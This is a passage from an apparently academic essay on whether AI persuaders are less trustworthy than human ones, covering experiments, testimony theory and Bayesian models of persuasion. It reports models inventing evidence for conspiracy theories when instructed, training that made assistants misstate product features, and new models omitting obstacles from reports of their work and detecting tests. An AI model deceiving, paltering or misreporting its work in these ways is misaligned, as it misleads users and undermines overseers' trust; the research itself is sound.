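The simplest way to engineer an AI's dishonesty is to tell it which side to argue. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3, an early language model, in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. They gave it a headline or a trivia statement and had it explain why the statement was true, or why it was false. Then 1,192 participants rated such statements, saw the AI's verdict and could revise their ratings. A wrong verdict changed more minds when it came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. But participants found an explanation less credible when it didn't logically support the verdict. The result needs some caution because one of the published examples is mislabeled. It lists the explanation that a plane's "black box" is bright orange as deceptive,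 although it is true.

Developers can also produce dishonesty through what they reward in training. Liang and colleagues tested small, older language models as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, and the assistant's information was that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or that nobody had recorded either way. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions trained to satisfy users. In one model, training raised the rate at which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

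| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is there | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is missing | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The customer hears only the assistant's answer. Before training, about 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature were based on information that it did. After training, only 39% were. These figures assume that the three cases are equally common, as they were in the test. Liang and colleagues found that what the model told customers depended much less on the facts after training, even though it wasn't much more confused about them and nobody had told it to lie. Much the same can happen when developers reward persuasion directly, since models tend to become less accurate as they become more persuasive.

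An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false, which researchers call paltering. Tarsney gives the example of a politician who says some people may have to pay higher taxes under his plan, when he knows that everyone will. He also describes a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of the same group. Viewers conclude that the group is unusually criminal, even though no presenter says so and every report is accurate.

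An AI sometimes misleads people in ways its developer didn't want. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the company's new models were more likely than an earlier one to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new models did about as well as the earlier one on most other alignment tests. OpenAI had already held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* explains that tests of that model had found problems with deception, and that it gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

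These tests covered how models report on their own work, which isn't the same as persuading voters. But suppose Joan asks an assistant to check the revenue figure against the other country's accounts. If it can't open the file, checks a newspaper article instead and doesn't mention this, she will trust the figure more than she should, though no deployer wanted that. Developers don't fully control what training produces, so they can't fully determine how honest an AI is.

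### The conspiracy experiments

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how far instructions alone can make a model argue against the truth. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their confidence in the theory again after a short text conversation with the model. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for its assigned side. A separate AI fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

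One participant, for example, was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could be due to chance. The second used GPT-4o as OpenAI offered it at the time, and the standard safeguards made little difference. That model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against one.

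A truth advantage is how much better true claims persuade than false ones when the persuader is equally skilled. There wasn't one on average in these two experiments, but there may have been one for big changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The third experiment added a truth constraint, an instruction or training that limits an AI to claims it holds to be accurate. The researchers stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it that its arguments must always be accurate and truthful. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered it by 11 points.

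This drop seems to have had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief among the participants in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. Costello and colleagues treat this experiment as exploratory because they didn't preregister a separate plan for it, though the design was the same as in the second experiment apart from the instructions.

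The fourth experiment used four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards. The researchers again gave them permission to invent evidence. This is how all the models did when they had orders to argue for a conspiracy theory:

| Model | Conversations where it tried | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
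| GPT-4o, truth constraint | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite instructions to argue for it, and sometimes refused outright. So a developer can build a capable model that largely resists instructions to mislead, but the other three developers had not done so.

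The models that said the most false things were not the most persuasive. Fewer than half of Claude's claims were false, compared with nearly nine in ten of Gemini's, but Claude changed belief more. With so few models, this is weak evidence. But in the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average. Costello and colleagues think the models often paltered, which means they chose suggestive facts and left out the context. If they are right, requiring each claim to be true will never fully protect listeners.

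In the first experiment, participants didn't penalise the model for misleading them. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger than those who heard the case against it (4.11 compared with 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said they had learned more new information. Both groups thought the model was about equally unbiased. Trust in AI also rose slightly more among those who were misled, by 0.52 points compared with 0.37 on a seven-point scale. This may be because the model was agreeing with something they already half believed. In an analysis that pools all four experiments, however, participants rated the model more highly when it argued against the theories, and the paper doesn't explain the reversal.

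After the conversation, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people almost 6 points less convinced than at the start. The belief of the participant who worried about chemicals from planes ended at 10%.

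That is encouraging, but the conditions were about as good as they could be. The correction came immediately, from a system that had the whole conversation and the instructions behind it. If Joan's chatbot misleads her, probably nobody will tell her, and a rebuttal she happens to see a month later won't address the particular claims she heard. Still, the experiment shows that people can drop a false belief quickly if somebody shows them what was wrong with the evidence.

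In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, the proportion who would post in support rose by about 9 points, which could have been chance, and with Gemini there was no clear change. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputations.

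They take this as good news, because false beliefs that people keep to themselves don't spread. But friends can't correct a belief they never hear about. People also vote in private, so a campaign that wants Joan's vote doesn't need her to post anything.

The experiments provide little direct evidence on whether AI is worse than people, because they included no human persuaders. We don't know how well a skilled human liar would have done with the same participants and the same freedom to make things up. The participants were also all undecided, and a model might have found it much harder to persuade someone who was sure the theory was false.

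### What is left of the objection

A defender of the symmetry argument can say that people engineer dishonesty in other people too. Governments were training propagandists, and fraudsters were giving scripts to recruited callers, long before chatbots existed. This seems right, so the objection can only be that dishonesty is easier to engineer in an AI. A propaganda office takes years to build and is full of people who might expose it. The deception in the conspiracy experiments took a paragraph of instructions, which three of the four newer models followed nearly every time.

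Lower costs probably mean more deception, but how much more is unclear. Engineered dishonesty hardly changes how chatbots compare with people if one chatbot in a thousand has a deployer who wants to mislead, but it could reverse the comparison if one in five does.

Honesty can also be engineered. Costello and colleagues cut GPT-4o's false claims by about three-quarters with a few lines of text, whereas no instruction would reliably stop 300 canvassers from exaggerating. OpenAI likewise found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions in its new models' reports. *Truthful AI* describes hypothetical systems that even their deployer couldn't get to lie, and GPT-5.2 came fairly close to this in the conspiracy experiment. If every chatbot were built this way, the ease of engineering would count in favour of AI.

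But a deployer who wants to mislead people will choose a model that allows it or modify one that doesn't. The first conspiracy experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained not to refuse, and it worked as well as they wanted. Engineering a model to be honest therefore protects the customers of honest deployers, but it protects other people only if dishonest deployers have no good alternative.

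The objection does show that an AI's good track record may not carry over when its instructions or training change. The standard GPT-4o's claims were false 4.5% of the time when it was told to argue against conspiracy theories and 22.8% of the time when it was told to argue for them, with no other change. Suppose Joan has used an assistant for a year, checked it often, and found it nearly always right. That gives her good reason to trust it tomorrow, provided that its instructions and training stay the same. It gives her much less reason to trust a campaign's chatbot that runs on the same underlying model, though the two may write exactly alike.

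People change with their roles too, and an honest friend may shade the truth after taking a job in sales. But Peter would probably know about the job, and his friend would bring some of his old habits and scruples to it. New instructions can change a chatbot completely in a moment, and Joan may never see them. So she needs to know how reliable this model is under this deployer's instructions, and she can't learn that from the general record of AI systems.

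### Holding AI to a higher standard

*Truthful AI* and Tarsney both argue for stricter standards for AI, but in different forms. *Truthful AI* proposes a rule against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI of the time should have been able to recognise as such. Nobody would have to prove what the system intended or what harm it did. If the other country's accounts are public and show that investment fell, a chatbot that tells Joan otherwise has broken the rule, whether or not its deployer planned it.

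*Truthful AI* considers a rule requiring AI systems to be honest, meaning that they assert only what they believe, and finds it too weak. A developer might reward a system both for making a false claim and for believing whatever it says. The system could then sincerely believe the falsehood and pass every test of honesty. A rule requiring truthfulness doesn't have this loophole, because it compares what the system says with the facts.

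It does nothing about paltering, though. *Truthful AI* suggests that users could ask follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would call the last statement misleading. If it was misleading, a truthful system would have to say yes. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people can't question an advertisement, they may not think of the right question, and a clever system could discourage them from asking. The third conspiracy experiment supports him, since GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when nearly all of its claims were accurate enough to pass.

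Tarsney therefore defines deception by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the available relevant information and enough time to think. Suppose Joan is 30% confident that the tax is a good idea, and would be 60% confident in semi-ideal conditions. A conversation that raises her confidence to 80% brings her closer, from 30 points away to 20. One that raises it to 95% leaves her 35 points away, so it is deceptive, even though it moved her in the right direction and may have contained only true statements.

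The standard is what Joan herself would think, not what an expert thinks she should think. Tarsney chose this standard because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide which beliefs are rational and then build systems that steer people towards them. An AI that hid evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly believe vaccines are safe would count as deceptive on his definition if people with the full evidence would be less confident. The drawback is that Joan might reason badly even with all the information, and a chatbot that led her to the truth would then count as deceiving her.

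It would also be very expensive to find out what thousands of people would believe after studying a question properly. Tarsney proposes two cheaper measures. One is a separate AI trained to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. The other is a set of rules requiring AI-generated content to come with the name of the exact model, its instructions and its full unedited output. Joan could see from the instructions that the campaign had told its chatbot to invent evidence, but not what the campaign had rewarded in training. Disclosure would also be hard to enforce if anyone could run a capable model privately.

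Any rule of this kind needs someone to apply it. *Truthful AI* acknowledges that whoever judges what counts as false could become a tool for censorship or propaganda. McKenna has a similar concern about rules for persuasive AI in general. If a health service uses a chatbot to promote a new vaccine, people who doubt the vaccine will also doubt that the chatbot meets the conditions for acceptable use, and the argument about vaccines will also become an argument about the chatbot. A rule against negligent falsehoods would be easiest to apply to plain matters of fact, such as last year's tax revenue, and would not cover whether the tax is fair.

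These proposals don't clearly contradict McKenna. Neither *Truthful AI* nor Tarsney shows that AI is currently wrong more often than people, so one could accept both proposals and still agree that a claim isn't suspect merely because it came from an AI. One reason *Truthful AI* gives is that people may care less about an AI's freedom to lie than about a person's, and that reason has nothing to do with error rates.

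*Truthful AI* and Tarsney both deny that AI and people fail in the same ways. *Truthful AI* relies on the idea that what restrains human liars works poorly on AI, while Tarsney relies on AI's greater reach and skill. Someone who sees no systematic difference between AI and people would need other grounds for treating them differently.

If strict standards worked, they would give AI an advantage over human persuaders. Inspectors could put thousands of questions to a campaign's chatbot before an election and then check that the campaign was using the same version with the same instructions, but they can't do anything similar with a canvasser. Inspectors would learn less, however, if the model could detect a test and behave better during it. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than the model before it.

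## Whether the credibility of the source separates AI from people

If inspectors tested the campaign's chatbot and found it exactly as accurate about tax as Peter's canvasser, some philosophers would still say that Peter has something Joan lacks, because the canvasser gave him his word. That would matter most for testimony, such as the report about the other country, which Peter and Joan both had to take on trust. The source of an argument, such as the one about fairness, may seem to stop mattering once the listener has thought the argument through.

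### Giving someone your word

When the canvasser tells Peter that investment didn't fall, Peter could treat the claim as evidence, as he would a thermometer reading. The canvasser is usually right about such things, so his saying it makes it more likely to be true. But he also seems to be offering a kind of guarantee. If the claim turns out to be false, Peter can complain that the canvasser let him down, which would be an odd complaint about a thermometer.

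The philosophers Angus Ross, Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran have each developed a version of this idea, known as the assurance view of testimony. On this view, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and invites you to rely on him, which gives you a reason to believe him. An article about ChatGPT in The Conversation uses the view to distinguish trustworthy speakers from merely reliable ones. ChatGPT might be reliable, but it isn't a moral agent and can't take responsibility for what it tells people, so it gives them no assurance.

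Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a stronger conclusion. They start from the premise, accepted by most writers on the ethics of AI, that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. They explain this by arguing that responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse or suffer punishment. We tell remorse from irritation at the consequences by people's faces and tone of voice, and it's hard to say what remorse would be in something like a filing cabinet. But they stress that their argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

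Sparrow and Flenady combine this premise with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of what it is to claim something. For Brandom, making a claim commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and behaving accordingly. He imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child says the right words without really meaning them. If claiming something means taking on responsibilities, and machines can't have any, then machines can't claim anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives us no reason to believe it unless one or more people accept responsibility for it.

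This seems too strong. A forester can learn a tree's age by counting its rings, though nobody takes responsibility for the rings. Sparrow and Flenady might reply that botanists answer for the method, but the rings would be just as good a guide if there were no botanists left to do so. If a chatbot's tax figures have been right 98 times in 100, the next one is probably right too, whether or not anyone takes responsibility for it. A defender of the assurance view can accept this and say that Joan has evidence but not testimony, which leaves the question of whether evidence is better when it comes with a guarantee.

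A well-known objection, pressed by Jennifer Lackey, suggests that it isn't. Suppose Peter's wife overhears the canvasser from the kitchen. The canvasser has guaranteed nothing to her, since he doesn't know she is there, but she seems to have as good a reason as Peter to believe the report. And if the canvasser were usually wrong, his guarantee would give Peter little reason to believe the report, however sincere it was. The guarantee entitles Peter to complain if the report is false, but it doesn't make the report more likely to be true.

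Accountability may make people more reliable indirectly, because those who expect complaints have a reason to check their facts. If that is why accountability matters, its value depends on how much more careful it makes them. A canvasser who lives on Peter's street may be much more careful than one who is leaving town tomorrow.

People can also take responsibility for words that they didn't write. TALK2CLAUDE's *Argumentum ad machinam* (2026), a newsletter essay, proposes that we ask who is prepared to defend, revise or retract an argument, not who wrote it. By that standard, a campaign that publicly answered for everything its chatbot told voters could give Joan much of what the canvasser gives Peter. That promise would be risky, because the chatbot writes a new argument for each voter and nobody at the campaign has read most of them. In other cases it may be unclear who should answer. *Lies,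 Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, raises the possibility that companies will fund assistants through advertising and sell control over the assistants' biases to the highest bidder. The bidder would then shape answers that appear under the company's name.

### Trusting what works

Other philosophers base trust on reliability. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that some chatbots draw on large datasets or on websites such as Wikipedia, so it may be better to trust their output than other people's testimony. On this view, people have no advantage in principle, and Joan should trust whichever source is right more often.

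Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp have proposed an account of trustworthy AI that requires more than a good record but less than a conscience. They think that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from its designers' intentions, and others from whatever it does that keeps people using it. If hospitals keep a diagnostic system because it finds tumours, then it ought to find tumours, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so.

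J. Adam Carter replied that this works well for a diagnostic system because its function is to represent how things are. He doubts it can easily be extended to systems with other functions without counting too many of them as untrustworthy.

A campaign keeps using its chatbot because it wins votes, so winning votes is the chatbot's function. If it wins them by inventing figures, it is still performing that function well, and someone who judged it only on that basis would have to call it trustworthy. The chatbot reliably gets Joan to agree, but she wants a source that is reliable about tax. A general-purpose assistant falls somewhere between the chatbot and the diagnostic system, because people keep using it partly for its accuracy and partly because they enjoy talking to it.

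So even if trust rests on performance, Joan needs to know which performance the deployer cares about, and she may find this hard to work out. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. For instance, people often judge strangers by whether they sound knowledgeable about the subject, but a chatbot can sound knowledgeable about any subject.

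### Whether an argument can stand apart from its source

An argument screens off its source if, once someone has fully assessed the argument, knowing the source gives them no further evidence about the conclusion. If *C* is the conclusion, *A* is the argument and *S* is the fact that a particular source produced it, *A* screens off *S* when P(*C* | *A*, *S*) = P(*C* | *A*).

In an online debate about AI-assisted writing, one participant held that signs of AI use may affect whether we bother to read something, but that judging it more harshly once we have read it is "pure prejudice". Another replied with two comparisons. We might expect an essay in Comic Sans, a font that serious writers tend to avoid, to be bad, but if we read it and it's good, we should forget about the font. If we read a psychology paper and learn that its author has faked data before, however, we should trust its findings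 less than if someone else had written the same words, no matter how carefully we have read it.

The participant who had complained of prejudice said that distrusting the fraudster is also prejudice, though perhaps appropriate, and still thought that a text that is compelling on its merits should get similar scrutiny whoever wrote it. But reading the text should remove only the suspicion raised by the font, because the reader can then see any carelessness the font might have indicated. The fraudster's name is still a clue to whether the data are real, which the reader can't tell from the text.

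A reader can study an argument carefully and still not know how reliable its source is. Suppose the argument relies on ten independent facts that she can't check, and fails unless all ten are true. If the source gets each fact right with probability 0.95, all ten hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the source gets each one right with probability 0.85, the figure is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The text could be the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether the argument probably works.

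Checking some of the facts helps in two ways. Suppose Joan thinks her source is equally likely to be the more accurate one or the less accurate one, so the chance that all ten facts are true is about 40%. She looks up five of them and finds that all five are true. Now only the other five can be wrong, and the probability that her source is the more accurate one rises from 50% to about 64%. The chance that all ten facts are true is now about 65%.

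Even checking every fact may not be enough, because somebody chose which facts to include. Suppose that ten countries have introduced the tax, and Joan thinks it equally likely that investment held up in eight of them or in only two. Her source tells her about one country where it held up, and she confirms this. A source that picked a country at random would be four times as likely to report this if the number were eight rather than two, so she should now be 80% confident that it is eight. But a source that was always going to pick a country where investment held up would have reported one in either case, so she should stay at 50%. Even after checking the only fact in the argument, Joan still needs to know who picked it and why.

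*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that much of AI persuasion could work this way, by highlighting many pieces of evidence and ignoring others, but it offers little support for the idea. The conspiracy experiments offer some support, since GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories when it mostly kept to accurate claims.

Even when a fact is true, therefore, its source still matters unless the listener also knows what the source left out. But this applies to canvassers too, so it is not yet a reason to prefer a human source. Peter's canvasser may have picked his example just as selectively, and he may be the one who gets each fact right only 85% of the time.

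Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that ignoring the source is appropriate where people can inspect claims directly, but that the source is evidence where they can't. One of Loi's examples is a conservative policy institute arguing for a carbon tax. Its reasoning may be identical to an environmental group's, but the institute presumably suffers for saying it, which suggests that it has good reasons.

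This sort of evidence is harder to get from a chatbot. It can tell Joan that it used to oppose the tax and reluctantly came to support it, but no friends will be angry with it for changing sides. People fake reluctance too, and Loi mentions a popular guide to persuasion that advises speakers to admit a weakness first to seem honest. When there is a real sacrifice, the deployer makes it. If a business lobby's chatbot supported taxing profits from shares, Joan would have good reason to take notice.

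Loi also thinks that people should judge the source and the argument separately. AI systems don't always do this. Loi asked several of them to score the strength of policy arguments from 0 to 1, attributing each argument to different groups. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.36 on average when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got about the same score with either attribution. Based on the models' written assessments, Loi suspects that doubts about whether a group would really say such a thing affected the score for the argument's strength. An unlikely byline is a reason to doubt who made the argument, but it doesn't weaken the reasoning. Joan would be making a similar mistake if she decided that the fairness argument was weak because a chatbot wrote it.

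### Human authorship as evidence about evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in July 2026 that knowing a human expert wrote something helps readers judge how good its evidence is. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes much of his argument, and philosophers debated it in the comments.

Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often don't know enough to follow every detail, so they have to decide what to read, how far to trust the author and when to stop and look for an independent source. He thinks that knowing an expert wrote the text helps with all of these decisions, even if an AI would have produced the same words.

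One of Schwitzgebel's reasons is that an expert's choice of words reflects knowledge that the expert may not be aware of using. Another is that approving a text takes much less thought than writing one. Someone reading an AI's draft will tend to accept a roughly correct word, when writing from scratch would have required them to find the right one. So if a colleague sends him an argument that a chatbot wrote, he learns only that the colleague read it and didn't object.

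A commenter called Meme said that they sometimes couldn't follow a passage Claude had written and had no confidence that it made sense. This made Meme realise how much they had been trusting human authors. When a person had written a difficult passage, Meme assumed that it was coherent and worth the effort to understand.

The source also matters when a step in an argument seems to be missing, because the reader hasn't finished assessing the argument. The gap may be in the argument or in the reader's understanding. If the author is a careful expert, the reader may reasonably assume that the author considered the step and left it out because it was easy to supply. That assumption is riskier for an AI's argument if AI systems are more likely to leave out steps that nobody could supply.

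Schwitzgebel's case assumes that human experts think better than language models. One commenter disputed this assumption, which is clearly not true of every subject. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, gave the example of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had just disproved it using Claude Fable 5, which found an explicit counterexample. The conjecture says that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain test, it can be run backwards using other polynomials. Anyone with algebra software can confirm that the new formulas pass the test but send two different starting points to the same place, so they can't be run backwards. Once someone has checked this, it doesn't matter whether a machine found the formulas.

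Braham had also asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would still be worth reading if it came from an AI. Kris Rhodes answered that a proof would be, but that readers have to decide what to do with something a computer claims is a proof. Rhodes thought they shouldn't bother with it yet, though such a claim might be worth checking in a few years. Even then, readers won't know beforehand whether a text contains a proof, and will need some reason to spend time finding out.

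Someone who worked on AI proofs at OpenAI told Kenny Easwaran about generating about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, so a paper picked at random would have about a 1% chance of being worthwhile.

Patrick Lin pointed out in the same discussion that philosophy has nothing like the algebra software, and most political argument doesn't either. Readers in either field can rarely confirm that an argument works, so the credibility of its source matters for longer.

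Much of the debate was about whether human authorship still matters once a paper is published. Dale Miller agreed that it is useful evidence about an unpublished paper found online. But he thought publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. A commenter called Marketeer made a similar point. Another, Grumpy Logician, replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic much more deeply than the reviewers. Miller accepted that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he wasn't sure how much he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI.

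Another reason to think that authorship still matters after publication is that reviewers let some bad papers through. Suppose, using invented figures, that they accept 80% of good papers and 5% of bad ones, whoever wrote them. If 20% of the papers that people submit are good, 80% of their published papers will be good. If only 5% of AI-written submissions are good, just 46% of the published ones will be. Reviewers are equally strict with both groups, so the difference comes from the share of submissions that are good. If AI wrote better papers than people, the comparison would go the other way.

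Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but objected to journals requiring human authorship because there is no public way to verify it. Journals would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches, which would favour people the editors already trust. Ordinary readers have the same problem, because even if human authorship is good evidence, they can use it only if they can tell whether a person wrote the text.

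### When being convincing stops being evidence

Most people who hear an argument don't check it step by step. They accept the conclusion largely because they find the argument convincing. The more often the same persuader would convince them of something false, the weaker that reason is.

The table compares two imaginary persuaders. In each case, the listener starts 50% confident in a claim and knows how the persuader usually performs.

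| | Ordinary persuader | Super-persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces her if the claim is true | 60% | 95% |
| Convinces her if the claim is false | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.19 |
| Confidence she should have if convinced | 75% | 54% |
| Confidence she should have if not convinced | 33% | 20% |

The likelihood ratio here is how much more likely she is to find the argument convincing if its claim is true than if it is false. The ordinary persuader is three times as likely to convince her of a truth as of a falsehood, so being convinced should raise her confidence to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The super-persuader convinces her of most claims, whether true or false, so being convinced should raise it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or 54%. She learns more when the super-persuader fails, because a claim that even it can't make convincing is probably false.

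This is a simple way to understand Ari Deller's argument in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*. Deller expects future AI to be "super-persuasive but not super-truthful", and the argument depends on the second half of that phrase. A persuader that convinced the listener of 95% of truths and only 20% of falsehoods would be more persuasive than the ordinary one, and being convinced by it should raise her confidence to 83%. Persuasiveness does harm when a persuader can convince her of false claims almost as often as true ones.

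The resulting defeater is undercutting, because being convinced by the super-persuader is not evidence against the claim and leaves the listener with about as much reason to believe it as she had before.

Deller worries about how common convincing bad arguments will become. As McKenna makes clear in his commentary on the paper, this worry doesn't rely on the old sceptical thought that any argument might be misleading. Ordinary persuaders sometimes convince people of falsehoods too, but being convinced by one is still a good reason to believe something.

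People might respond by becoming more careful, since psychologists have argued that humans evolved a capacity for "epistemic vigilance", which helps them avoid being misled by others. Deller argues that if AI arguments get past our vigilance, the problem remains, and that if we become vigilant enough to reject these arguments, we'll reject the good ones along with the bad and lose knowledge that way. But vigilance could be selective. If listeners learned to resist the super-persuader more often when it was wrong, so that it convinced them of 70% of truths and 30% of falsehoods, being convinced would again justify 70% confidence. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people can learn to do this.

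The argument is also weaker where people can test a claim by something other than whether they feel convinced. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would be just as valid if a super-persuasive AI had found it. Deller is mainly concerned with contested subjects such as politics and ethics, where such tests are rare.

Joan's fairness argument falls between these extremes. She has thought about it, so she has more to go on than a feeling of conviction. She could ask whether someone who risked losing money should pay the same tax as someone whose wages were guaranteed. But a very skilled persuader might have picked this argument because people like Joan tend not to spot its flaws. The persuader would then also have produced her sense that she has examined it carefully. It would be better for her to use a check that doesn't depend on her own conviction, such as asking an opponent of the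 tax for the best reply.

Deller also worries about people who already know what they want to believe. Motivated reasoning is easier for someone who can get an excellent argument for any conclusion on request.

### Gifted human advocates

The argument from the table applies equally to a sufficiently persuasive person. If a barrister convinced juries of 95% of the true claims she made and 80% of the false ones, being convinced by her would give a jury just as little reason to believe any particular claim. Juries who knew her record should discount being convinced by her in the same way.

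The difference is in how often people encounter such persuaders. Suppose a listener can't tell which kind of persuader produced an argument, but knows what share come from super-persuaders. If she starts at 50%, being convinced should raise her confidence to:

| Share of arguments from super-persuaders | Confidence she should have if convinced |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One in ten | 71% |
| Half | 61% |
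| Nine in ten | 55% |

A few brilliant human advocates have little effect overall, but if anyone can run a super-persuasive AI, these systems might produce most of the arguments people hear.

The calculation partly supports both Deller and McKenna. McKenna prefers an explanation based on the quantity of AI arguments, because Deller's depends on a forecast about how powerful AI will become. McKenna is right that a super-persuader has to be common to do much damage. But extra arguments from ordinary persuaders would leave the listener's confidence at 75%, however many there were.

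The forecast is also less speculative now that Hackenburg and colleagues have found AI more persuasive than human experts in text conversation. But Deller's argument depends on AI being almost as persuasive about falsehoods as about truths. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o was when it was free to invent evidence, but not when the researchers told it to be accurate. So an AI can be persuasive about truths without being equally persuasive about falsehoods, at least when its deployer wants it to be accurate.

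Deller therefore recommends regulating persuasive AI and doing technical research to make it more truthful. McKenna thinks these remedies are too small because he sees the problem as overproduction, which rules about individual products would do little to prevent.

### Whether the listener has to know

Suppose Joan's chatbot is a super-persuader. If she knows this, she should be only 54% confident in what it has convinced her of. If she doesn't know whether it is one, but knows that half the arguments around her come from super-persuaders, she should be 61% confident. The same is true of Peter if he can't rule out that an AI wrote his canvasser's script. AI can therefore weaken the support for beliefs that people get from other people.

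If Joan has never heard of super-persuaders and has good reason to think that the chatbot is an ordinary one, it is rational for her to be 75% confident. But if half the claims a super-persuader argues for are true, only 54% of the claims it convinces people of are true. Like the driver among the fake barns, Joan is reasoning well, but if her belief is true, that is largely luck. Her belief can therefore be badly supported even if she knows nothing about persuaders, but it becomes irrational only once she knows something about this one or about persuaders in general.

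An AI can persuade people who don't know it is an AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no evidence that an AI became less persuasive when the researchers described it as an expert and implied that the expert was human. However, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved.

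Reliable labels would help if every AI system were a super-persuader and no person were. Joan could then be 75% confident in what convinced her when the persuader was a person and 54% confident when it was an AI, instead of 61% confident in all of it. Honest canvassers would benefit too, since what chatbots do would no longer lead her to discount what canvassers told her.

But an AI that convinced Joan of 95% of truths and only 20% of falsehoods would deserve more confidence than the canvasser, and it would carry the same label as the super-persuader. She would do better with a label showing how often the system, under its current instructions, had convinced people of falsehoods.

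## How accurate AI and human persuaders are

To write a label like that, someone would have to check a large number of the claims that chatbots make when they try to change people's minds. These checks could also test step 5 of McKenna's argument, that we have no reason to think AI less reliable than people, deliberate deception aside. Several research groups have now done some of this checking. Some studied only AI systems, while others gave AI systems and people the same task.

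### Nearly half a million claims

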